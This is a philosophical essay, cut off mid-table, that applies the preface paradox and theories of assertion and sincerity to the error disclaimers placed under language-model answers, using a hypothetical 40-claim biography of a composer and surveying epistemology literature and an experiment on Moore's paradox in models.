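According to Kim, in *This paper surely contains some errors*, Christopher New and Sharon Ryan argue that when an author's fallibility is strong enough evidence of a mistake in the book, the author may be irrational to believe each of its claims. Smith, in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, describes a case of Ryan's in which a fallible source reports that a book contains a falsehood. Ryan concludes that an author with real justification for every claim should dismiss the report. On this view, evidence of error is either too weak to justify believing that there is an error or strong enough to undermine the claims, and the author avoids inconsistent beliefs in both cases.

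In a later paper Ryan proposed a general principle that, roughly, if you have good reason to believe each of a set of claims, and also good reason to believe that one of them is false, you are not justified in believing any of them. This seems too sweeping. In an example that Smith takes from Francesco Praolini, a publisher's omniscient and truthful referee tells an author that the book contains one false claim, and the author can't dismiss the report. If the book set out most of what the author believes, including "two and two is four" and "I am not a turnip", Ryan's principle would imply that the author is not justified in believing any of it.

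Smith suggests that learning that a set of claims contains an error removes justification only from the claims that had the least to begin with. Suppose you tell an eminent primatologist three facts about primates, one from an encyclopedia, one from a newspaper and one that you overheard. She replies that one of them is wrong but is called away before she can say which. On this view, you may keep the first two beliefs and drop the one you overheard. If all the claims are equally well supported, you should drop them all. Similarly, somebody who learns that one box in a row of cereal boxes is empty should stop believing that any particular box contains cereal.

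Ryan and Smith therefore agree about a model answer whose claims all have the same support. If we learn that one of the biography's 40 claims is false, we should believe only that each is probably true. A measured error rate is weaker evidence of an error than the referee's report, because it usually makes an error likely rather than certain, but it is much better evidence than an author's memory of old reviews.

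When the claims differ slightly, Smith's proposal has an odd result. Suppose one claim has a credence of 0.90, the other 39 have 0.95, and claims with higher credence are better justified. On learning that there is an error, the author drops the weakest claim and keeps the rest. But if there is an error and the other 39 claims are true, the weakest claim must be false. Smith accepts conjunction closure, so on his view the author should now believe that it is false, although the probability of that is only about 0.11. Smith does not measure justification by probability, and he recognises that a related case raises the question of how finely justification divides into levels. If the levels are broad, the author must drop all the claims of nearly equal justification, which avoids the odd result but gives up most of the author's beliefs.

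### What the disclaimer is about

Simon Evnine and Sherrilyn Roush read the disclaimer as a belief about the author's own beliefs. The claims in a history book are about history, whereas the disclaimer is that something the author believes is false. Evnine points out, in a passage that Clarke quotes, that knowing one is fallible doesn't require "an accurate inventory of one's beliefs". An author might suspect that some belief outside the book is false, without being able to name it and without doubting any of the book's claims.

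Clarke answers with an argument that brings the conflict back:

1. At least one of the beliefs I put forward in this book is false.
2. The beliefs I put forward in this book are exactly p₁, …, pₙ.
3. My belief that p is false just when p is false.
4. So at least one of p₁, …, pₙ is false.

An author could easily believe all three premises. Evnine was mainly discussing a disclaimer about everything a person believes, and nobody has a complete list of their own beliefs. A book's claims are easier to list, and Kim adds that an author doesn't need a superhuman memory to keep track of them, since a computer can do it.

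The second premise is almost guaranteed to hold for a model's answer, because the software that checks the answer works from a list of its claims. The software may miss some claims, so Evnine's way of avoiding the conflict is not completely ruled out. But if it missed two claims, and these had the same error rate as the listed ones, we should expect 0.1 errors among the missed claims and 2 among the listed ones. A reader who sees the notice under the biography has no reason to think that it is about the two missed claims.

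Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the preface paradox*, makes the two statements compatible by tying them to different grounds. The book is probably all true judging by the author's efforts to remove errors, but it probably contains errors judging by the author's past experience. However, a reader wants to know how likely an error is given all the evidence, and the author can have only one answer to that question. For the biography, a tester can find this likelihood by counting errors in answers that the model had already tried to check.

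Kim notes that authors write that there are surely errors in a book, or that some are bound to remain, and rarely write "there are errors in this book". Kim treats "surely" and "bound to" as evidentials, which are words that mark where a speaker's information comes from. For example, Wintu, a language of northern California, has a hearsay marker that lets a speaker say "I am drunk" and indicate that other people report it.

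In Kim's view, "surely" can signal that the speaker is relying on evidence he does not yet have and can't specify. His example is Bill, a physics student who says that quantum mechanics is surely false because there is bound to be some phenomenon it cannot explain. It would be odd for Bill to assert flatly that quantum mechanics is false, since he has no evidence. He expects that evidence exists and hopes his listener will accept this. An author who writes "there are surely errors" is doing the same. The remark is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the author rationally believes that there are errors, and the paradox requires that belief.

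The obvious objection is that authors do have evidence, because reviewers have found mistakes in their earlier books. Kim replies that if this evidence were good enough, authors could say flatly that their books contain errors, and they don't. Perhaps they avoid saying so only because it sounds as if they know where the errors are. But Kim thinks an author who adds "I don't know where" is just admitting to a lack of evidence, as Bill would be. This part of the argument is weak, because one can have excellent evidence that a crowd contains a left-handed person without knowing who it is. Wilder's preface also admits to errors flatly, without any "surely".

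Kim has another reply, which matters more for models. He says that if a track record does count as statistical evidence, the author's claims start to look like lottery tickets, and the author is no longer rational in believing each of them. OpenAI and others have published this kind of evidence about their models. Because the evidence exists and is specified, Kim's reading of "surely" doesn't apply to a notice based on it, and by his own argument the flat claims lose their support.

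Kim suggests that authors who write that a book *probably* contains errors may be describing how easily they would change their minds. You may fully believe both that you had your birthday dinner in Los Angeles and that you are not a brain in a vat, but new evidence could overturn the first belief more easily. An author's belief that everything in the book is true is the most open to revision, so the author can fully hold it and still say "I am probably wrong". This reading is hard to apply to the biography. When a tester reports that 87 per cent of similar answers contain an error, "probably" has its ordinary meaning of a frequency and doesn't describe how easily anyone would change their mind.

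### Jennifer and Professor Socrates

Clarke imagines that Jennifer, a historian, has just given a series of lectures based on her book. A Professor Socrates accuses her of arrogance. He argues that she has made many claims and thinks each one is true. If they are all true, she has made no errors, so she has in effect claimed to be infallible. Jennifer replies that she has claimed no such thing. She doesn't want to retract any of her claims, but she never addressed whether she had made a mistake somewhere. If she had addressed it, she would have said that she was sure to have made some.

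In the dialogue, Jennifer seems reasonable and Socrates absurd, which Clarke takes as evidence that her beliefs are consistent. If they were inconsistent but tolerable, her natural reply would be to admit that she contradicts herself but deny that this is irrational, which Clarke finds a much worse answer. The dialogue also rules out the repair to Evnine's reading, because Jennifer and Socrates agree on the list of her claims and on what makes a belief false.

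Clarke makes belief depend on context to explain how Jennifer can be right. A context is the set of possibilities a person takes seriously at a given time. The person also ranks possibilities by plausibility, and believes a statement in a context if it is true in all of the most plausible possibilities there.

Suppose Jennifer had written the composer's biography. When she writes that the composer was born in Lyon, she considers other places of birth, and her documents rule them out. She doesn't consider the possibility that she has misread a document while writing the book. In the preface she does consider it, and because she finds a book with a slip in it more plausible than a flawless one, she believes that the book contains an error. In that context, she believes only that each claim is very likely. Her beliefs are therefore consistent within each context. Clarke argues that this is all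 the consistency we need, because we consider the premises and conclusion of a valid argument together, in one context.

One might object that if Jennifer thinks about her documents and her fallibility at the same time, she should believe every claim and also that one is false. Clarke first replies that no human can keep a whole book in mind, and that authors seldom attach such disclaimers to works as short as a journal article. He then argues that even an ideal thinker would not end up with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose one expert tells you that team A will not win tonight's basketball match, another tells you that team B will not, and you know that draws are extremely rare. You should believe that there is good evidence for each prediction, rather than believing both experts and also that one of them is wrong. Similarly, an author who is thinking seriously about their own fallibility should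 believe only that each claim is probably true.

The first of these replies does not work for a model's answer, because forty claims fit on one screen with the notice directly beneath them, and companies attach the same notice to answers of three sentences. Only the advice given to the ideal thinker still applies, so readers who take the notice seriously should treat each flat claim as if it said "probably". Clarke expects Jennifer's fallibility to fade into the background once the next questioner stands up, and a notice that appears under every answer may fade in the same way. If it does, readers will believe the claims outright, but only because they have stopped thinking about the notice. Clarke's account keeps readers consistent at each moment, but it never lets them fully believe the claims and heed the warning at the same time.

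Frank Hong draws a bolder conclusion about the knowledge version of the paradox in a 2023 paper, whose abstract is on PhilArchive. He argues that the best way to keep closure is to say that we do not know much in any given context.

### Asking more of belief than high probability

Hannes Leitgeb keeps the half of the Lockean thesis that says whatever we believe must have a probability above the threshold, but he denies that a high probability is enough for belief. As Flaminio and colleagues describe it, he also requires the strongest proposition a person believes to be stable, meaning that its probability would stay above the threshold if the person learned anything compatible with it. All the person's other beliefs follow from this proposition, so they are consistent and closed under conjunction.

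The belief that ticket 1 in a hundred-ticket lottery will lose is not stable, because its probability drops from 0.99 to 1/2 if we learn that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 has won. The biography's disclaimer isn't stable either, because the probability of an error falls from 0.87 to 0.05 if we learn that the first 39 claims are true. Pollock relied on this second calculation, and Leitgeb can use it without concluding, as Pollock does, that the author should believe all 40 claims.

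The test for stability is that each possibility a belief leaves open must have a probability greater than λ/(1 − λ) times the total probability of the possibilities it excludes, where λ is the threshold. This multiplier is 19 at a threshold of 0.95 and 1 at a threshold of 0.5, where the test becomes the condition for closed Lockean beliefs.

Flaminio and colleagues also prove that some threshold between one half and 1 yields a closed set of beliefs that goes beyond logical truths exactly when the probabilities contain a "step", a possibility more probable than all the less probable ones combined. If four possibilities have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, the first two are steps, because the first is more probable than the other three combined and the second is more probable than the last two combined. A threshold of 0.6 then lets us believe that the first possibility is true, and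 a threshold of 0.9 lets us believe that one of the first two is.

For the biography, the possibilities are the patterns of true and false claims. If errors are independent, a pattern with one more error is 19 times less probable. But for any number of errors from 0 to 38, there are at least 40 patterns with exactly one more, so together they are more probable than any single pattern with that number. The only step is therefore between 39 errors and 40. The author can have closed beliefs only if the threshold is very close to 1, and then the strongest of them is that the 40 claims are not all false. This is consistent but useless, and Leitgeb's stricter condition can't allow any more.

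Shorter answers do much better. An answer with up to 13 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, is more likely to be flawless than to contain an error. At a threshold of about one half, the reader may therefore believe everything in it and should not believe that it contains an error. At a threshold of 0.9, this works for at most two claims. OpenAI's figures suggest that gpt-5-thinking's responses contained about a third of an error on average, so for many of them, having no errors was probably by far the most likely outcome. Shared errors also help, as with the two composers with the same name.

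This account awkwardly makes what we believe depend on how many other claims we are considering. If we ask only where the composer was born, "Lyon" has a probability of 0.95 and passes the test at any threshold below that. If we ask all 40 questions together, we must suspend judgement about Lyon too. A defender can accept this and make belief relative to a question, but the account then moves close to Clarke's. Lina Maria Lissia and Jan Sprenger, in a paper listed on PhilArchive, keep the other half of the Lockean thesis, on which high credence is sufficient but not necessary for rational belief.

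Smith ties justification to whether a mistake would need explaining and gives up any link between justification and probability. He wants to keep closure partly because believing several claims is hard to separate from believing them all together. Someone who fills in a truth table with a T under each claim and then hesitates over the column for their conjunction seems not to know what "and" means.

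Smith also concludes that a conjunction is exactly as well justified as its least justified member, because we need to explain only one of its false parts to explain why the conjunction is false. This may be right for justification, but an answer's weakest claim is a poor guide to the chance that the whole answer is flawless.

On Smith's theory, whether the biography's claims are justified depends on where they come from. If the model copied a birthplace from a retrieved parish register, a mistake would need explaining. If it produced the birthplace from memory, and we know only that 95 per cent of such claims are true, a mistake would need no explanation beyond the 5 per cent error rate. The claim is then no better justified than the belief that a particular lottery ticket has lost. A measured error rate does not justify the disclaimer either, since it too is only a statistic. So the reader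 would suspend judgement about both the unsourced claims and whether the biography contains an error.

### Believing that the book is close to the truth

Cevolani (2017), in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, argues that an author can accept the whole book even when it is probably false. Scientists often do this with theories. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it is much closer to the whole truth about its subject than the true but uninformative statement that planets orbit the sun. On this account, an author accepts a book because it is the best available approximation to the truth, and the disclaimer is a reminder that it is only an approximation.

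The details are simplest when a subject consists of n independent yes-or-no questions and a book answers some of them. Cevolani measures the book's closeness to the truth by

(true answers − φ × false answers) / n,

where φ says how much worse a false answer is than a true answer is good. Since the author doesn't know which answers are true, they use the expected value. Adding a claim with probability p changes this by (p − φ(1 − p))/n, which is positive when p is above φ/(φ + 1). Cevolani also requires p to be above one half, so that nobody accepts a claim and its negation. The book with the highest expected score therefore contains every claim above the threshold and no others.

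With φ at 4, the threshold is 0.8. If the biography answers all 40 questions about the composer, its expected score is (38 − 8)/40, or 0.75. A biography that made only one claim would have an expected score of about 0.02. The long version scores much higher, even though it probably contains at least one false claim and the short one is probably true.

Easwaran's scoring of separate beliefs gives the same threshold, but it lets the author also believe that one of the claims is false. Cevolani's author accepts the conjunction of the claims and rejects the statement that one of them is false, despite having good reason to think that statement true. Many people would say that this author doesn't *believe* the book at all. An engineer, for example, can accept Newton's theory to design a bridge without believing it. Cevolani replies that the engineer accepts the theory because it is useful, whereas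 his author is aiming at the truth, as believers do.

The distinction is fair, but it doesn't quite meet the objection. If I believe that the composer was born in Lyon, I will be surprised to learn that she was born elsewhere, but the author in Cevolani's account will not be surprised to learn that the book is false, and may already know that it is. Cevolani even says that the author can accept the book while believing that it will turn out to be false, which is hard to distinguish from the belief he wants the author to reject.

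However, the proposal better explains why a model should publish the biography than why many books should be published. The theorem requires separate, independent statements, and a checker's list comes close to that once redundant claims are removed. Measured error rates supply the probabilities. A company that knows these rates and has decided how bad a false claim is can work out which claims to include, but it would be wrong to tell users that it therefore believes the answer.

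Leitgeb has a separate proposal, which changes what the author is taken to say in the body of the book. As Cevolani describes it, someone who publishes a great many statements is committed only to the vast majority of them being true. With four statements, this might mean that at least three are true. For the biography, the statement that at least 36 of the 40 claims are true has a probability of 0.95 if errors are independent, and it doesn't conflict with any version of the disclaimer. Of all these accounts, this one fits measured error rates best, since it is almost a statement of an error rate itself. Cevolani objects that it gives too little information about the subject. A user who asked only where the composer was born wants to rely on the sentence "She was born in Lyon", and learns very little from a promise that at least 36 of 40 sentences are true.

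## How sure must a speaker be to state a claim flatly?

People believe many things they would not state without qualification. Someone who thinks the composer was born in Lyon may say so over dinner but refuse to put it on a memorial plaque. Philosophers look for a norm of assertion, a rule for what speakers need before they state a claim flatly. The main proposals are that they must know the claim, be certain of it, have good reason to believe it, or simply be right. The choice matters a great deal for the composer's biography, which makes 40 flat statements, each with a credence of 0.95.

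### Reasons to demand knowledge

Timothy Williamson holds that one must assert a claim only if one knows it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, he compares asserting without knowledge to giving a command without the authority to do so. Much of the evidence comes from how people respond to flat statements. If I tell you that John is in his office, you may ask "How do you know?", and replying that I never claimed to know doesn't excuse me from answering. If I reply "well, I think he is", I have replaced my statement with a weaker one. And people who can't answer the question "Is John in his office?" usually say "I don't know", although the question was about John, not their knowledge.

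Lotteries also suggest that a flat statement needs something other than a high probability. Suppose you hold one of 2,000 tickets, and the draw has taken place but the result hasn't been announced. The probability that your ticket lost is 0.9995. Yet if I tell you "your ticket lost" based only on the odds, many people feel that I have done something wrong. You would assume that I had seen the result. Williamson's explanation is that I don't know that your ticket lost. My remark would be hardly any better if the lottery had sold a million tickets, but it would be better if I had read the result in a newspaper, even one that misprinted one result in a thousand.

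Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, explains the oddity by what the listener needs. A speaker should help the listener reach a belief that is warranted in the listener's own situation, and someone who knows only the odds can't inform anyone that a ticket lost. In one of his examples, Sheila, who is allergic to nuts, has split a muffin with Aaron, who merely dislikes them. She thinks it very unlikely that the muffin contains nuts, and she may tell Aaron flatly that it doesn't, though she isn't sure enough to draw that conclusion for herself. This raises a problem for a model that writes the same biography, word for word, for a curious concertgoer and for the editor of an encyclopedia, because it might be sure enough to state a claim flatly to the concertgoer but not to the editor.

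The other proposals are attempts to explain the same evidence with different requirements. Matthew Weiner defends a truth norm, on which people may assert whatever is true. He explains the lottery case by general principles of conversation, such as that "your ticket lost" is hardly worth saying unless the speaker has seen the result. In Neri Marsili's variant, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, truth is the aim of assertion and not a condition of permission. A speaker who says something false therefore fails to achieve the aim but doesn't break a rule.

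Jennifer Lackey requires only that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe. She thinks people who have strong evidence for a claim, and recognise its strength, may assert it even if they can't bring themselves to believe it for reasons unrelated to the evidence. This is the easiest of the traditional norms to apply to a language model, because we can ask whether the evidence supports a claim without first deciding whether the model believes anything.

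Vollet (2020) argues in *Certainty and Assertion* that a speaker must be certain of a claim to assert it, and that knowledge is not enough. Certainty in his sense depends on how well the evidence supports the claim, not on how sure the speaker feels. A man convinced by his guru's book that he is a cabbage should not assert it, however sure he feels. How much support is enough varies with the conversation, much as the height that counts as "tall" does. If I say that Robert is certain to arrive at ten, and you point out that there might be an exceptional traffic jam, I can reply that I didn't mean it was *that* certain. Vollet uses this flexibility to answer the objection that a certainty norm would forbid most of what people say.

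### The case for asking very little

Mandelkern and Dorst (2021), in *Assertion is Weak*, think all these requirements except belief are too strict, and that belief itself requires very little. In their example, John is bringing takeaway for dinner. Liam thinks it 55 per cent likely that John will choose Indian food, with Chinese, Thai and Italian some way behind. When Mark asks what John will bring, it is ordinary for Liam to say "He'll bring Indian. That's his favorite, after all." In another example, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and everyone else holds one. They think Jill may even say "It'll be Claire" when asked who will win, although the probability that Jill is right is one in four.

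They also show how to construct such cases from the preface paradox. Ninety-eight people have accepted an invitation to a gala, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of not turning up. The probability that all of them come is only 37 per cent, but the organiser can properly answer "ninety-eight" when asked how many guests to expect.

The way people ask for and report assertions fits the view that a speaker can state a claim flatly without being certain of it or knowing it. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal question to answer with "Joe will win", while "What are you certain of about the race?" is a strange thing to ask. If Liam says that John will bring Indian food, Mark can report that Liam thinks so, but it would be odd to report that Liam is certain. "How do you know?" is also not always a fair challenge. If Liam says he doesn't know and answers only when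 Mark presses him for his opinion, it would be absurd for Mark to ask how he knows.

A defender of the knowledge norm can reply that these are predictions and guesses, which have weaker rules than assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that nobody has found a way to separate the two without already assuming a stricter rule for assertions. I think a reader of the biography should have some sympathy with the defender. Most of Mandelkern and Dorst's best examples concern the future, where everybody knows that certainty isn't available, and they admit that this makes a low standard more natural. But the composer's birthplace is a matter of record, and a user who reads a flat statement about it will probably assume it is based on something better than a guess.

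Their positive theory fits the biography better. They hold that people should state the strongest thing they believe about the question under discussion, and that a belief is a best guess, which trades accuracy against informativeness. Suppose the errors are independent. If the question is what the composer's life was like, the most likely complete answer is that all 40 claims are true. Its probability is only 0.13, but every version with one particular claim false has a probability below 0.01. If the question is how many of the claims are false, the most likely number is two, with a probability of 0.28. So a writer can offer the whole biography in answer to the first question and still admit to errors when asked the second.

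The importance of accuracy depends on the occasion. A clerk can help a shopper by guessing where the butternut squash is, but a witness under oath should not guess. Under the theory, the biography is therefore acceptable only if its readers are content with best guesses. The theory would also allow a writer to name the composer's most likely teacher, at a credence of 0.4, as flatly as a birthplace at 0.99, and readers could not tell that the writer was much less sure of the teacher.

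### The 38 true claims

Suppose exactly two of the 40 claims are false. The truth norm permits the other 38 and forbids those two, although the writer can't tell which they are. If the writer adds flatly that at least one claim is false, the text is bound to contain a false statement. But before anyone checks, the addition raises the expected number of breaches only from 2 to 2.13, because it is false only if every claim in the biography is true.

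A justified-belief norm permits all 40 claims, including the two false ones, if a credence of 0.95 justifies believing them. The certainty norm permits none if certainty means a credence of 1. Vollet's more relaxed version permits at most the claims that the writer knows, because Vollet treats knowledge as the minimum for certainty.

The writer may know the 38 true claims even while expecting two errors. Similarly, a teacher who has learned the names of 40 pupils and expects to get two wrong still seems to know the other 38. In a raffle with 40 tickets and two prizes, each ticket has a 0.95 probability of losing, the same as each name has of being right, yet nobody knows that a particular ticket has lost until the results are announced. The difference seems to be that the teacher's memory of each name depends on what that pupil is called. If Anna's name had been Maria, the teacher would probably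 remember "Maria", whereas the odds on a ticket are the same whether it won or lost.

A model could get 38 of 40 claims about a composer right by copying reliable sources or by guessing. If it copied her birthplace from a parish register, it would have written something different if she had been born in Nantes. But if it wrote that she studied in Paris because most French composers of her generation did, it would have written the same thing even if she had studied in Brussels. So a measured accuracy of 95 per cent doesn't show how many of the true claims satisfy the knowledge norm, which could be anywhere from none to all 38.

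Even a writer who knows 38 of the claims doesn't know which 38. Williamson's defenders say that someone who asserts a false claim they reasonably think they know breaks the rule but has an excuse. Critics object that this creates more senses in which an assertion can be proper. The excuse also looks weak for a writer who took each claim for knowledge while expecting two of them to be wrong.

If knowledge is enough for assertion, a writer who knows each of the 38 claims may state them one after another, because stating one doesn't stop the writer from knowing the next. Asserting them all as a single conjunction requires knowing the conjunction. If each claim has a probability of 0.95 on the writer's evidence and errors are independent, the conjunction has a probability of 0.95³⁸, or about 0.14. So either people can know each of many things without knowing them all together, or they can know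 something that is probably false on their evidence. Both options are uncomfortable, and the knowledge norm is compatible with either.

Even knowledge may not be enough. Lauffer (2024), in *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, accepts that speakers must know what they assert but argues that some situations can require a particular kind of knowledge. A doctor may know that a patient has pancreatic cancer only because an assistant said so, but should not tell the patient before looking at the charts. Someone who has never drunk a Bloody Mary may know from long experience with tomato drinks that it is disgusting, but still be the wrong person to say how it tastes. By the same reasoning, a model that has read every review of the composer's first symphony might know that it is dull but still be in no position to tell a user how it sounds.

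### Three ways to doubt what one has just said

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do." Yet the sentence could be true, because dogs can bark without my believing it. The usual explanation relies on a norm of assertion. By stating that dogs bark, I present myself as believing or knowing it, and then I say that I don't.

Compare three things that the biographer might write:

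- "She was born in Lyon, but I don't believe she was."
- "She was born in Lyon, but I could be wrong."
- "She was born in Lyon, she studied in Paris, her first symphony premiered in 1931 …, and one of these claims is false."

Moore's sentence, "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining," could be true, but nobody can sincerely assert it. "I could be wrong" admits doubt without denying belief, and people often add it to their statements. It conflicts with a strict certainty norm. Whether it conflicts with the knowledge norm depends on whether people can know things they could be wrong about. A long list of claims that includes an admission that at least one is false can't all be true, but the writer may have excellent reasons for every part of it.

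Mandelkern and Dorst think it matters whether a speaker expresses doubt together with a claim or separately. To them, "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't" sounds wrong, even though the speaker could assert the first half and admit the second on a different occasion. They also find nothing wrong with saying a war started in 1760 and adding, in a new sentence, that this is only a best guess. They propose that speakers must act as if they were absolutely certain of a claim, but only while they are asserting it. They admit they can't explain why there should be such a rule. If they are right, a notice under a biography is harmless because it is a separate act. A notice that the writer didn't believe the claims would still be unacceptable, because Mandelkern and Dorst think speakers have to believe what they say.

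The disclaimer also doesn't contradict any individual claim, because a different one may be false. To infer from the disclaimer that the claim about Lyon is false, a reader would have to accept the other 39 claims. A shorter answer requires fewer premises for this inference. If the answer makes only two claims, a reader who accepts the disclaimer and one claim must reject the other.

If at least one of n claims is false, the expected number of errors is at least 1, so the average credence in the claims cannot exceed (n − 1)/n. If the probability of an error is 1/2, the limit is 1 − 1/(2n). The last column of the table gives the probability of each claim after a reader learns for certain that the answer contains an error, assuming the claims are independent and each had a credence of 0.95 beforehand. This probability is 1 − 0.05/(1 − 0.95ⁿ).

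| Claims | Highest average credence if one is certainly false | Highest average credence if an error is at least as likely as not | Probability of each claim after learning of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.94 |

In the 40-claim biography, learning that there is an error barely lowers the probability that any single claim is true. In an answer of two claims, it makes each slightly more likely to be false than true, so the disclaimer withdraws about as much as the writer has asserted. With three claims, each is still more likely true than not, but at a probability of 0.65 a speaker could state them flatly only under a very lenient norm. The probability rises above 0.8 with six claims and above 0.9 with 14.

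The milder notice "This answer may contain mistakes" doesn't lower the credences in this way. But when the answer is a single sentence, the notice amounts to "She was born in Lyon, but I could be wrong", and a reader knows which claim may be mistaken.

### Do language models hear the clash?

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran the first test of Moore's paradox in language models. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with downloadable weights from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. They selected 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates generated by a language model, and gave each one three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" (a harmless sentence) and "but it isn't" (a contradiction). The models judged whether a speaker who said each sentence made sense. Overall, they accepted the harmless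 sentences most often, the contradictions least often and Moore's sentences in between, as people do. Rewording Moore's sentences generally didn't make them more acceptable.

If Moore is right that the absurdity comes from the act of asserting, it should disappear when Robin isn't asserting anything. The researchers therefore described a classroom in which Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds "but I don't believe that". Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. The classroom alone doesn't explain these increases, since acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. When Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

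These results might suggest that the models work out what Robin must believe in order to speak properly. To check, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation. Separately, they asked which situation she was probably in, given what she had said. A model that interprets speech by reasoning about speakers should give consistent answers to the two questions.

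As speakers, most of the models followed a belief norm. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't shake the feeling that it isn't. The models expected her to say that it was not safe, following her belief over her evidence. Most ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet as listeners, many of the same models thought that someone in her position could well have said this. With reasoning, such mismatches occurred in 27 to 58 per cent of the situations that a model ruled out as a speaker, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2 to 34 per cent.

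The written reasoning suggests that the models used a simpler method. When they saw Moore's sentence without any context, 70 per cent of their chains of reasoning went straight from a rule about assertion, or the name of the paradox, to rejection. None inferred what Robin was entitled to say from her evidence and beliefs. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, but here it is consistent with the mismatch between speaker and listener.

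The experiment included no disclaimers and no texts with several claims, so it doesn't show whether models notice a conflict between a biography and the disclaimer beneath it. But it gives a reason not to assume they would. A model that rejects Moore's sentence by recalling a famous rule may have nothing to recall when the doubt comes 40 sentences later and isn't about any particular claim. The models were also judging an imaginary person, so their preference for a belief norm doesn't show that their own flat statements match their confidence. Larger models may do better.

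### If a model asserts nothing

Norms of assertion apply only to those who assert, and philosophers disagree about whether language models assert anything. Reto Gubelmann, whom Zheng and colleagues cite, argued in a 2024 paper about agency that language models can't yet perform speech acts. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that models can't learn or understand causal relations, so they can't understand other minds, which they would need to do to perform speech acts. Many researchers would dispute the premise about causation.

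Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), take seriously both the view that some of what current chatbots produce is assertion and the objections to it, and they look for an account that does justice to both. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn set two conditions: a system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They conclude that a model without any fine-tuning fails the first condition. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, presents a dilemma in which either chatbots don't speak at all or we need a broader notion of responsibility that can apply to them.

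If models assert nothing, the biography can't break a norm of assertion, and Moore's paradox doesn't arise for it. Mallory (2023) compares how we engage with chatbots to how we engage with scientific instruments and models, which can give us knowledge without telling us anything. A thermometer reading of 21.3 degrees doesn't conflict with a label on the back that gives a margin of error of half a degree. The notice under the biography would then be such a label, and the company that wrote it would be the only speaker. Even if the model does assert its claims, the company's notice is one speaker's comment on another, like "my colleague may be wrong about that", which isn't absurd.

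The limits on how probable an error can be still apply to such a label, whoever or whatever produced the claims. Somebody also usually ends up asserting the claims. A user who copies "She was born in Lyon" into a concert programme is asserting it to the audience, and needs whatever knowledge, evidence or confidence the right norm requires.

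## Is one disclaimer for the whole answer enough, or must each doubtful claim be marked?

Even if the notice under the composer's biography is coherent and breaks no norm of assertion, readers may learn much less from it than the writer could have told them. *Sincerity in bulk* (Paterson, 2022) treats this as a question about sincerity.

Philosophers usually explain sincerity one speech act, such as an assertion or a promise, at a time. On a widely held view that Eriksson (2011) calls "Sincerity as Showing", people speak sincerely when their words express a state of mind they have, so someone who says it is raining is sincere if they believe it is. Paterson uses the preface paradox to argue against the natural extension of this view to books, on which a book is sincere if each of its thousands of assertions is. Paterson argues that to be sincere in bulk, authors must also mark, explicitly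 and as precisely as they can, any parts of the text they doubt.

Suppose a biographer is 99 per cent sure of each of 36 claims about the composer and 59 per cent sure of each of the other four, and believes any claim she thinks is more likely true than false. She believes all 40 claims, so each assertion is sincere. But she knows which four are most likely to be wrong, and a notice that the biography may contain mistakes doesn't help her readers identify them.

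Forbidding the biographer to assert claims she doesn't believe or know would not solve the problem. If belief requires a credence of 0.8, she doesn't believe the four weak claims, and the knowledge norm would also forbid her to state them flatly. But suppose she is 99.9 per cent sure of 36 claims and 85 per cent sure of four. She now believes all 40 by the 0.8 standard, and the four less certain claims still account for about 94 per cent of the errors she should expect. Only a norm that demanded certainty would make the extra requirement redundant.

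A biographer who is equally unsure of every claim can't single out any as weaker, so a notice about the whole text is as precise as she can be, and it satisfies the requirement. The same notice doesn't satisfy it for the biographer with four weak claims, who could have marked those four. Whether the notice is sincere therefore depends on what else its writer could have said, and readers can't tell that from the notice.

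Some doubts are about a group of claims. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight whatever they doubted in long model answers, including biographies. One reader wondered about the combination of a man's Italian ancestry and his San Francisco childhood. The same reader noticed that another answer said something was observed in 1054 and first detected in 1968. Putting "probably" on each date would not tell readers that the two don't seem to fit together. If the only risk in the composer's biography is that two composers had the same name, 40 separate hedges would mislead readers into expecting a few scattered errors. It would be much better to write one sentence about the whole answer, such as "I may have confused her with another composer of the same name".

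The company usually writes the disclaimer on a model's answer, and the model writes the claims. A company that knows only its model's average error rate is like the biographer who is equally unsure of every claim. If the model also produces a confidence for each claim, but the company shows users only the disclaimer, the company falls short of Paterson's standard, whether we count the company or the model as the speaker.

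### Two biographies with the same notice

Call the biography with 40 claims at 0.95 the even biography. The uneven biography has 36 claims at 0.99 and four at 0.59. It has the same expected number of errors as the even one:

36 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.41 = 0.36 + 1.64 = 2.

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 0.87 in the even biography and 0.92 in the uneven one, so it is coherent to write "This answer probably contains an error" in either. But suppose a reader has time to check four claims and corrects any errors they find.

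| | Even biography | Uneven biography, weak claims marked | Uneven biography, weak claims unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
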